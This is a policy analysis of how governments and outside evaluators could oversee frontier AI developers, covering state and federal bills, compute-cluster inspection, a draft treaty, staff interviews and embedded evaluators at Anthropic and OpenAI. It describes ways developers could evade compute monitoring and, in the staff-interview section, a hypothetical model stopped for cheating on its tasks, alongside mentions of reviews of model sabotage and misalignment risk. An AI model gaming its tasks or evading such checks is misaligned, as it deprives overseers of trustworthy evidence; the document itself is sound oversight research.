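Under California's SB 53, state officials learn about non-public safety work only through a summary that the developer writes. A summary of the virus test might reasonably have read, in full, "the model scored 12%, below our threshold". The state's Office of Emergency Services could ask for more, and a developer that valued its relationship with the state might agree.

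New York's RAISE Act harmonises directly with the Californian law, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), and has the same core duties to publish frameworks and report incidents to state officials. Its distinctive feature is an oversight office. Dunne (2026) groups the office with California's transparency rules and Illinois's audits as parts of what looks like a coordinated set of state laws. The office will presumably become better than other state bodies at noticing a suspicious report, but the reporting duties do not entitle it to the evidence behind one. The act once contained an audit requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes its removal to months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence.

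Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement should open at least some evaluation files, because an auditor can hardly confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without looking at those files. However, the auditor checks the company against the company's own framework, a weakness SB 315 shares with section 4(c) of the federal bill. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the framework and audit duties.

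The Massachusetts Senate bill has not become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes it as part of an emerging consensus among state bills, which focus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. A published framework describes how a company intends to test its models, but it does not give outsiders a right to see the results.

The three enacted laws share nearly identical definitions and enforcement mechanisms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard under the name "reverse federalism". Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would cut this process short by barring states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing or incident reporting. The Office of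 Rep. Trahan gives the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause targets, which suggests that the word "new" does not exempt existing laws. The bar also covers any requirement to provide access to models or evaluation results for an outside assessment. A state that found the federal access rights too weak could therefore not add its own, although its attorney general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue for penalties.

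ARI would give states more freedom to set their own rules. Compliance with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. Illinois could keep its audit requirement until a federal one matched it, and any state could set stricter requirements. Developers would face more variation between states, which the federal bill's sponsors want to prevent.

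### Private verifiers and government inspectors

Private verifiers can change their methods quickly, in addition to having the advantages in skill and pay that Brundage and colleagues point to. Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for a licence proposes its own tests and explains how it will keep them up to date, so a verifier would not have to wait for a new regulation whenever a method became obsolete. It could also hire a subcontractor for specialist questions, such as those on virology, while remaining responsible for the result. Fathom (2026) calls the bill the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification, but the organisation promotes this model and can be expected to favour a bill that makes it compulsory.

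*America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (Center for American Entrepreneurship, 2026) objected to the Illinois bill, arguing that no infrastructure exists anywhere to carry out such audits credibly. ARI, which wants much stricter regulation, agrees that there is no healthy market for verification today. Several groups test frontier models, but testing a model is much narrower than judging a whole company's safety practices.

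The federal bill allows for a shortage of verifiers. A very large developer need not retain one until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with capacity to take on the work. This is fair to developers, who cannot hire a verifier before one is available, but it means the duty might never begin. The annual audit requirement has no such condition and would start a year after enactment, even if there were too few competent auditors.

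A verifier's independence is harder to secure than its competence, because there are so few potential clients. If five companies qualify as very large and a verifier has no other business, at least one of them must supply 20% or more of its income, which the verifier might lose if it writes a harsh report. The bill makes independence from the AI industry a condition of the licence and leaves most of the detail to regulations on conflicts of interest. It does not explain how a firm that depends on fees from AI companies could be independent of them.

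Good evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories instead had auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund, and aware that others would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The effect might be smaller in AI, because a pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgement about a safety framework. But the old system's false reports came from auditors' incentives to please the factories, not from a lack of expertise.

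The FRONTIER Act has something like the rechecks, since the Under Secretary can order an assessment to reproduce a finding, but it does not provide for assigned verifiers or a central fund. It relies more on the threat to a verifier's licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if a model the firm verified turns out to fall short, unless the firm had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives firms a strong incentive to look hard, but also to recommend corrections for every conceivable fault, and a company that receives 200 recommendations may have trouble seeing which are urgent.

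Lawsuits would put little additional pressure on licensed verifiers. A verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and the victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps no firm would take the work, because damages from one catastrophe could exceed everything it owned. ARI accepts limited protection while government examiners are checking the same things, and would reduce it as the public comes to rely on the private firm.

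In ARI's first phase, government examiners would conduct every examination. Some would test the models, and a standing team, like the one the Federal Reserve keeps for the largest banks, would examine the company's practices. The two kinds of work complement each other because testers may find that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the developer has not responded, while the standing team may find that the developer never ran a test it had promised.

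The second phase begins only when a designated official certifies that accredited verifiers have enough capacity. The developer then also chooses a private verifier for each area of risk. In the third phase, the developer chooses one verifier and the government assigns another, and a marked difference between their findings prompts a review. Fees pass through a fund run by the regulator, no verifier may earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and verifiers and government teams rotate. The fund alone would not make a verifier independent, because a firm that wants the developer to choose it again still has a reason to be lenient. The government's verifier has much less reason to be, so comparing their findings could show whether the developer's verifier was lenient.

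ARI's plan would also give officials more direct access to internal records. Developers would file quarterly figures on how far AI has automated their research, including the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person reviews. If the regulator had questions about a filing, it could examine the developer directly or send an accredited verifier to inspect the underlying records.

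Starting with the government has its own drawbacks. ARI's proposal would need Congress to provide dedicated money and special authority over hiring and pay, and people with the necessary skills are scarce. Since working on the Carnegie study of SB 53, one contributor has joined the Californian office that receives the law's reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI, which gives an idea of how small the field is. ARI would restrict such moves for examiners and verifiers, which would protect their independence but might put off good candidates. CAISI's evaluations show that the government can do some of the work, but ARI expects volume to be a greater difficulty than competence as the number of developers, models and risks grows.

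Singer and colleagues are less concerned with who employs the inspectors. They want more capacity for outside evaluation, and they want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that automates AI research. Learning first from companies' reports takes few resources and is easy to correct, but officials will learn slowly if they see only summaries.

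ARI's position differs most from the FRONTIER Act on which questions a private firm should answer. ARI would eventually let verifiers check whether a developer has followed its framework, but never whether the framework is good enough, because that judgement shapes public policy. The federal bill gives that judgement to the verifier, who must decide whether a model's benefits outweigh the chance of mass casualties. A virologist can establish that a model answers 23% of the dangerous questions, but whether the public should accept that risk in return for better medicines is a political choice. Under the bill, a firm hired by the developer would make that choice first, and the government could overrule it only in an emergency.

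## Inspecting compute clusters

A verifier who reads test files learns only about models that the developer has disclosed. A developer could hide a model by keeping it out of those files, but it would still need a large compute cluster to train a large one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts AI development as large-scale if it uses thousands of high-end chips over several months. That many chips need a big building and a lot of electricity, so an inspector has a fair chance of finding them.

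### What an inspector could check

An inspector would probably begin by counting the chips and noting their type, because together these set an upper limit on how fast the cluster can work. Nvidia's H100, for example, can carry out about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, and some newer chips are more than twice as fast. In a cluster of 50,000 chips, an inspector could count the racks, open a random sample of them and compare the chips' serial numbers with delivery records.

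Inspectors can check the declared number of chips against the site's power readings. If each chip, with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts, then 50,000 of them draw about 70 megawatts when busy. A site that declares 50,000 such chips but draws 140 megawatts probably has more chips than it declared. Power readings can also help inspectors tell whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Customers' demand usually rises and falls over the day, while a training run keeps its chips busy around the clock except when it fails and restarts.

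An inspector can tell from the network layout whether the chips could all work on one task. Training requires very fast links because thousands of chips constantly exchange results, whereas chips running a finished model for customers can work in small groups. If the chips are in separate groups of 64 with only slow connections between groups, the site could hardly carry out a conventional frontier training run without rewiring.

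The software that assigns work to the chips keeps job records, which typically show who started each job, when, and on which chips. A frontier pretraining run would usually appear as one job, or a string of restarts, that occupies much of a cluster for weeks. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a fuller record that lists each job's chip-hours, chip type and time window, and links research jobs to their code and data and to any AI agent that started them. The company would sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In one invented example, research that makes models more capable takes 64% of the computing, serving customers takes 19%, and 7% of capacity is idle.

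Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against a company with strong reasons to cheat. Such a company might leave out chips that it rents elsewhere, or label capabilities research as something else. With further measures, they think an auditor could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, that is the equivalent of 60,000 H100s. This is accurate enough to show how a company divides its computing, but the remaining error could still conceal a frontier model.

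A supervisor could do some of this remotely. The developer could send live power readings and job records. Satellite images can show new buildings and cooling equipment, though Baker and colleagues class such images as a less robust supplement. Someone still has to visit occasionally, because remote data cannot prove that the meter covers the whole site or that the records include every rack.

To look for a hidden training run, an inspector could pick chips at random and check what each is doing. If the run occupies 5,000 of 50,000 chips, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one chip from the run. If it occupies only 500, the inspector would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance. These odds hold only if the inspector can tell what a chip is doing, which is difficult when the developer controls the software that reports it.

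### When a cloud company owns the site

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, so an inspector needs evidence from both. The cloud company knows how many chips the site has, how much power they use and which customer rented which ones, while the developer knows what its computing jobs were for. But the laws and bills that grant access mostly address the developer.

The European Commission's implementing regulation requires the model's provider to give access and does not mention the building's owner, despite BSA's objection about rented systems. A provider that rents its chips can hand over its own job records and settings. If the cloud company refused to open the server hall, the provider could argue that it should not be fined because it had not acted wilfully or negligently. That argument would be weaker if the provider had knowingly signed a contract that kept inspectors out.

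Lawmakers could close this gap by placing a duty on the site's owner as well. They could also require developers to train frontier models only at sites whose owners have agreed in advance to admit inspectors. The second rule would be easier to apply to a data centre abroad, since the developer would have to obtain the agreement as a condition of selling its model. Shared sites would still be difficult to inspect, because the owner may confine an inspector to the developer's racks to protect other tenants' secrets. The inspector would then miss any racks the developer had rented under another company's name.

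### Estimating the size of a training run

An inspector can estimate how many operations a training run took from the hardware, then estimate it again from the model, and compare the results. Take a cluster of 50,000 chips that trains one model for 70 days, or about 6 million seconds. (All the figures are illustrative.)

50,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 40% utilisation × 70 days ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations

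Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful calculation. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

The estimate from the model uses its number of parameters and the number of tokens in its training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11 parameters) × (5 × 10^13 tokens) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The 6 is a standard approximation. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter.

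Suppose the developer declares only 2.5 × 10^13 tokens. The model then accounts for 6 × 10^25 operations, which leaves half of the cluster's work unexplained. The developer may have trained a second model, used more data than it declared, or lost five weeks to failed runs, and inspectors should be able to tell which from its training logs. If the estimate from the model is larger than the estimate from the cluster, the cluster cannot have done all the work, and the developer probably used another site as well or started from a model it had trained earlier.

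Small gaps between the two estimates mean little, mainly because utilisation is hard to measure from outside. The hardware estimate would be 0.9 × 10^26 at 30% utilisation and 1.5 × 10^26 at 50%, so an inspector who had to guess could not tell whether this run had passed a legal threshold of 10^26. The estimate from the model can also be wrong, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had 2 × 10^12 parameters but used only 4 × 10^11 for each token, an inspector who entered the total would get five times the correct figure.

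Reinforcement learning complicates the calculation because the model spends much of the time generating attempts at tasks. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on an attempt takes about six. If the example model generated 3 × 10^13 tokens of attempts and then trained on a third of them, each activity would take 2.4 × 10^25 operations, and together they would add 40% to the total. A law has to specify whether generation counts as training. Generation is also hard to detect, since chips generating attempts behave much like chips serving customers. Dean and Larsen count it as part of a company's internal use of its models, alongside coding agents and evaluations.

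Developers can also split a run between sites. Two clusters of 25,000 chips would each perform only 0.6 × 10^26 operations, so an inspector who visited one of them would see a run well below the threshold. Serving customers, by contrast, makes a cluster appear to do more training than it does. If a third of the 50,000 chips answered customers' questions throughout the 70 days, only 0.8 × 10^26 operations would be left for training. Chips may switch between the two kinds of work from hour to hour, so an inspector would need the job records to tell training from serving.

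### Frontier models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations

Several laws and bills use 10^26 operations to decide which models or companies they cover, assuming that the most capable models take at least that much computing to train. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. These errors are an argument for inspection, because outsiders made the estimates without access to the hardware or the records.

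According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification on Twitter, the figure includes reinforcement learning. The post also quotes Anthropic as stating that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. One reply points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the word "most" allows for exceptions.

This most weakens laws that apply model by model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the government no right to the code, data or weights of most of these Claude models, however capable they were. South Korean officials would have the same difficulty using their power of entry to check a developer's compliance with its safety duties, which have the same threshold.

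Laws that apply to whole companies are harder to avoid. Anthropic would fall under the FRONTIER Act if its largest model crossed the compute threshold, even if most of its models did not. But a developer whose models all stayed below the threshold would fall outside every tier, whatever its revenue, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a developer could do this on purpose. The EU's AI Act is less vulnerable to this because it presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations but also lets the Commission designate models that use less compute.

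American lawmakers could also lower their threshold to 10^25. That would restore coverage for now, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, so any fixed number goes out of date. A low threshold would also gradually cover small companies and university laboratories whose models are no longer near the frontier.

A measure of the company's total computing would be harder to avoid. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The example run above took 84 million chip-hours, which at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost $168 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending. An inspector who looked only for one very large run would therefore miss most of what such a company does with its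 chips, including the experiments that make the next run more efficient.

Kaplan's article is mainly about another possible measure, pretraining loss, which is how poorly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. An inspector could measure loss on the model itself, regardless of which chips had trained it. But loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns of three drawbacks that a complete system of limits would have to mitigate.

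backslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to be monitored may soon be enough to train dangerous models. This is a serious problem for agreements with high thresholds, but inspection is still useful, because even 10^25 operations would keep 5,000 H100s busy for about two months at 40% utilisation.

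### The EU's wording and a draft treaty

The EU's phrase "infrastructure used for hosting" suits the evaluation of a known model. Hosting normally means running a finished model for its users, and the developer may have trained the model on a different cluster. The Commission could ask to see the training cluster too, but the regulation does not mention chip counts, power readings, network layouts or job records. The regulation is also not designed for finding undeclared models, since each request concerns a particular model.

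A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is much more detailed. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses human abilities, which MIRI expects would lead to human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote a shorter published version, acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

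The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs approval, and before it starts the government concerned must report all the training code and data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the facility. Training cannot begin until both have approved it in writing, and they must check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. They may not remove data or storage devices. An international technical body can then monitor the run, demand checkpoints and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

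The developer needs approval before a run, so it loses time to any delay. If it withholds data, the technical body can refuse the run. In the EU, by contrast, the model may stay on sale during a dispute over access.

The draft also resolves several ambiguities in the calculation. Its definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning. It counts operations as their 16-bit equivalent or as the raw total, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching number formats. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, have fast links or work together over a network, which covers a run split between sites. Each government must enforce the limits on every entity in its territory, whether the developer or a cloud company owns the data centre.

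Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a prohibited run on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow. They would need only 18 days to reach 10^22, so the limit would do much less to prevent a smaller run that should have had approval.

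The draft provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, approves these inspections. Its active decisions require consensus, so as worded, either country could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

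The two texts also differ on who may record the inspectors' work. The European Commission may require a provider to switch off logging that would track the Commission's evaluators, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This prevents the provider from learning which tests to prepare for. The MIRI draft requires logs of access to training data, which would help a government find out who had leaked a secret. Different rules could reasonably apply to inspectors who test a model and those who read the training data.

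MIRI's low thresholds avoid the problem raised by Anthropic's disclosure, but they are very restrictive. By the estimates Scher and colleagues cite, the ban would already have applied to the training of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), both of which anyone can download. A domestic supervisor that only wanted to know what a developer was training could adopt the rules on counting and on-site review without the ban.

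### Which techniques exist

Much of the research on checking compute goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights, as MIRI's report on verification also suggests. Inspectors would examine only a sample of chips, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large secret stock. The design covered only large training runs, because sampling could miss small ones.

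Baker and colleagues build on this work by separating an inspector's two tasks, which are to check that a cluster's declared uses are true and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. They identify six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle do both. If a developer evaded one layer, another might still catch it.

| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
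|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips certify or log what they run | Some features are already common, but using them for verification raises unsolved problems |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Suitable taps and the methods of analysis still need development |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total use, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Power meters exist, but the analysis is unsolved |
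| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to use, with unclear effectiveness |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Simple and well precedented, with unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence without the developer's help | In use in other fields, but hard for outsiders to verify |

These layers have to work against a government that is determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that such a government could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with continuing physical access to the chips and rely on tamper-resistant mechanisms only later. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, was still recommending that an industry consortium led partly by CAISI create hardware testbeds and coordinate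 the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

A domestic supervisor has an easier task than a treaty inspector. Without new technology, it can compare a developer's job records with the cloud company's invoices, the electricity supplier's meter and the chip maker's deliveries, and a court can punish anyone who falsifies these records. Some companies are already moving toward such checks voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing between uses, and describes a plan for embedded outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

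The verification layers that need the least preparation all depend on people. A developer can program a chip to misreport the job it is running, but a large training run takes many engineers, and any one of them may know that the inventory leaves out a building and could tell inspectors.

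## Staff interviews and evaluators stationed inside companies

An engineer who knows an inventory leaves out a building may not mention it until an inspector asks. Interviews can also reveal things nobody wrote down, such as who argued against a release or which part of a safety case its own author doubts. Bank supervisors routinely ask executives how they became comfortable with a decision. Even a vague reply is useful, because it suggests the bank made the decision without much thought.

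METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models drew on internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. Managers and lawyers can polish a written answer before sending it. In an interview, the evaluator can ask follow-up questions immediately and may learn of evidence that a document request would have missed. For example, an evaluator who doesn't know that a company has a second monitoring system won't ask for its logs, even with a broad right to records. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders notice what they are missing.

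Inspectors need to check what staff tell them, because people forget, guess and protect their friends. Suppose three engineers separately explain why a training run stopped. Two blame a hardware fault, and the third says it was stopped because the model was cheating on its tasks. The inspector can use these conflicting accounts to decide which logs to check.

### Rules for interviewing staff

The inspector should choose whom to interview. If the company chooses, it will tend to send senior people who have prepared, while the engineer who saw the problem may be three levels below them. Former employees and contractors are also worth interviewing because they have less to fear from the company. Many have signed confidentiality agreements, so a law would have to override those agreements for conversations with inspectors.

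Voluntary interviews work with staff who want to talk, but interviewing the rest requires a legal power to compel them to answer questions. That power can also protect willing witnesses, who can tell colleagues that they were legally required to answer.

The right against self-incrimination limits supervisors' power to compel answers from staff. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets individuals, but not companies, refuse to give the government testimony that might incriminate them. An engineer who falsified a test could stay silent, but the company would still have to produce its records of the test. Federal law lets an agency compel a witness's testimony with the Attorney General's approval, but prosecutors then may not use it, or any evidence derived from it, against the witness. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *DB v Consob* (2021) that regulators may not punish individuals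 for refusing to give answers that could expose them to criminal or similarly punitive penalties.

It is often worth protecting a witness from punishment, since a safety inspector's main aim is to learn what happened to the model. American aviation has long offered similar protection. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a scheme run by NASA usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator.

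Anyone whom a federal agency compels to appear may bring a lawyer, but that lawyer often works for the employer and will tell it what the employee said. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, issued a rule to make it easier to exclude lawyers who represented several parties in one investigation. A federal appeals court rejected the rule in 1991 and required concrete evidence that the lawyer's presence would obstruct the inquiry. A legislature could avoid this dispute by requiring the developer to pay for a separate lawyer of the employee's choice.

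Employees who talk to inspectors or evaluators need protection from retaliation. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors may talk to plant workers in private, and an employer may not punish a worker for giving them information. California's SB 53 protects a narrower group, mainly staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers what they disclose to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so an engineer who answers their questions depends largely on the company's permission.

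### The word "personnel" and Article 68

The FRONTIER Act addresses all these questions with a single word, "personnel". Section 5(e) gives the licensed verifier of a very large developer a right of access to the developer's personnel. This puts a duty on the developer but no clear duty on employees to answer questions. A developer could send a lawyer with every engineer. It could also offer a manager instead of the engineer the verifier asked for, and argue that the engineer was not reasonably necessary to the assessment. Former employees are probably not "personnel".

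Article 68 of the EU's Digital Services Act is more precise than the FRONTIER Act but in some ways weaker. The European Commission may interview any person or company that consents about the subject of an investigation, and may record the interview. If the interview is held outside the Commission's premises, the Commission must inform the national regulator, whose officials may ask to assist. "Any person" includes former employees, contractors and competitors, so the Commission can approach more people than a verifier could under the FRONTIER Act. But they may all decline, and their employer has no duty to produce them.

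The Commission's power to question staff is stronger during an inspection. Under Article 69 of the same act, Commission officials may question any member of staff at the company's premises. If an employee gives a misleading answer and the company fails to correct it in time, the Commission may fine the company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover.

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models contain no equivalent of Article 68. The Commission can send the company written questions under Article 91, and the company's lawyers can write the answers. The closest thing to an interview power is the right under Article 75a to question staff, but that right applies only to inspections of AI systems.

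An engineer may still talk to the AI Office voluntarily, and Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. A formal interview power would mainly settle the status of the engineer's statements. In *Intel v Commission* (2017), a competition case under a similar rule, the Court of Justice held that the Commission must record any interview it conducts to gather information for an investigation, including informal ones. The company can then see the statement and dispute it.

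### Bank examiners and resident nuclear inspectors

An interviewer needs to know whom to ask and what to ask, which is hard to learn in a short visit. Regulators of the largest American banks solve this by assigning people to one bank for years. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank groups. The teams spend most of their time reading reports from the bank, some of which arrive daily. They also meet regularly with people at every level, from the board to specialists in a single business, and occasionally examine one subject in depth. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, may question a bank's officers under oath.

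There is reasonably good evidence that more attention from supervisors helps. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which receive more of the supervisors' time, with similar banks in other districts. The closely watched banks held safer loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

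The NRC goes further and stations at least two resident inspectors at each of the country's 54 nuclear power plants. The plant's operator must give them free office space and immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. Its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors leave a plant after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the people who run it. Nuclear operators had been legally required to provide employee-like access for decades when AI companies presented it as a major concession in 2026.

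Inspectors stationed on site can miss very large problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving about a centimetre of steel liner. The corrosion had gone on for years while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when one of the bank's trading portfolios lost more than $6 billion in 2012. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left data on the portfolio out of its routine reports to the OCC and had not told the agency how fast the portfolio was growing.

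The JPMorgan case supports the view that an inspector's right to information matters more than being stationed at the company. British bank regulators tend not to station staff at banks, because most of what they need arrives electronically. Most of the evidence at an AI developer is in files, unlike at a nuclear plant, where inspectors have to look at pumps and valves. On this view, AI supervisors would need to be on site mainly for work that requires direct access to the weights, because remote access would create a security risk.

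This argument is convincing for documents and logs. A supervisor who could read the company's internal messages remotely would probably learn more than one who worked on site without access to them. But being on site helps with conversation, because a nervous engineer may say in person what they would never put in a message. Staff can also move sensitive discussions elsewhere if they know supervisors have access to their messages. Banks forbid staff to discuss business on personal messaging services partly so that supervisors can read what they write, and AI developers would need a similar rule.

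### Wills's case for supervising AI developers

Wills argues for bringing this model to AI because legislators do not yet know which risks will prove serious, so detailed rules written now may be too strict on some points and useless on others. Supervisors can start by collecting information and passing good safety practices from one developer to another, and use their stronger powers only if they find a serious danger. Wills points out that officials use versions of this approach in aviation, food and drug safety, and environmental protection, where companies also know more than the government.

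Supervisors can use their discretion to encourage openness, applying lighter scrutiny to a developer that volunteers bad news and closer scrutiny to one that hides it. They can also see models that the public does not know about and how the company uses them, which no product test would reveal. However, a developer cannot always tell in advance what its supervisor will accept, and an official may use the powers too vigorously and hold back a useful product.

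Supervision on the scale of American banking would be feasible because the frontier AI industry is small. Teams of 15 to 20 would require 75 to 100 people for five developers, or 150 to 200 for ten. The industry could cover the cost through fees, as banks often do. Recruiting would be harder, because the staff must understand frontier AI well enough to know when an answer is wrong. Wills thinks government can attract some of these people by offering public service and real authority, even where it cannot match the pay.

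### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

No government has yet set up such a system for frontier AI, but two companies have let in private evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access, and cited bank supervision as a precedent. The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei made the commitment without waiting for competitors and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators' tasks do not include approving or stopping a training run, so they would lack a supervisor's authority even with much of the same information.

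In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how quickly AI may take over building its successors, and slower development generally. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Under such a law, embedded evaluators could report to a regulator, and their findings could lead to an order.

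Anthropic began carrying out its September commitment within weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work and would publish its results. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The METR team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto publication of their conclusions.

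Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block the review entirely, a veto it no longer has. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report.

METR's wider access led to far more redaction. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers catch up. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

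Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and it has said that they should own no equity in the company and should not depend on it. METR meets this standard financially, because it is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier companies' employees. It does accept a significant amount of free computing. Accenture is harder to judge because in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a multi-year business partnership that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but the partnership appears to conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer.

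OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess its models during training. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms below are for the evaluators with the most public information.

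| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, checkpoints, data, test results, monitoring records and researchers, for four agreed claims |
| Company's power over publication | No veto, but it can require some redactions | It can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
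| What the evaluator can disclose about redactions | Whether its findings depended on what the company removed | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

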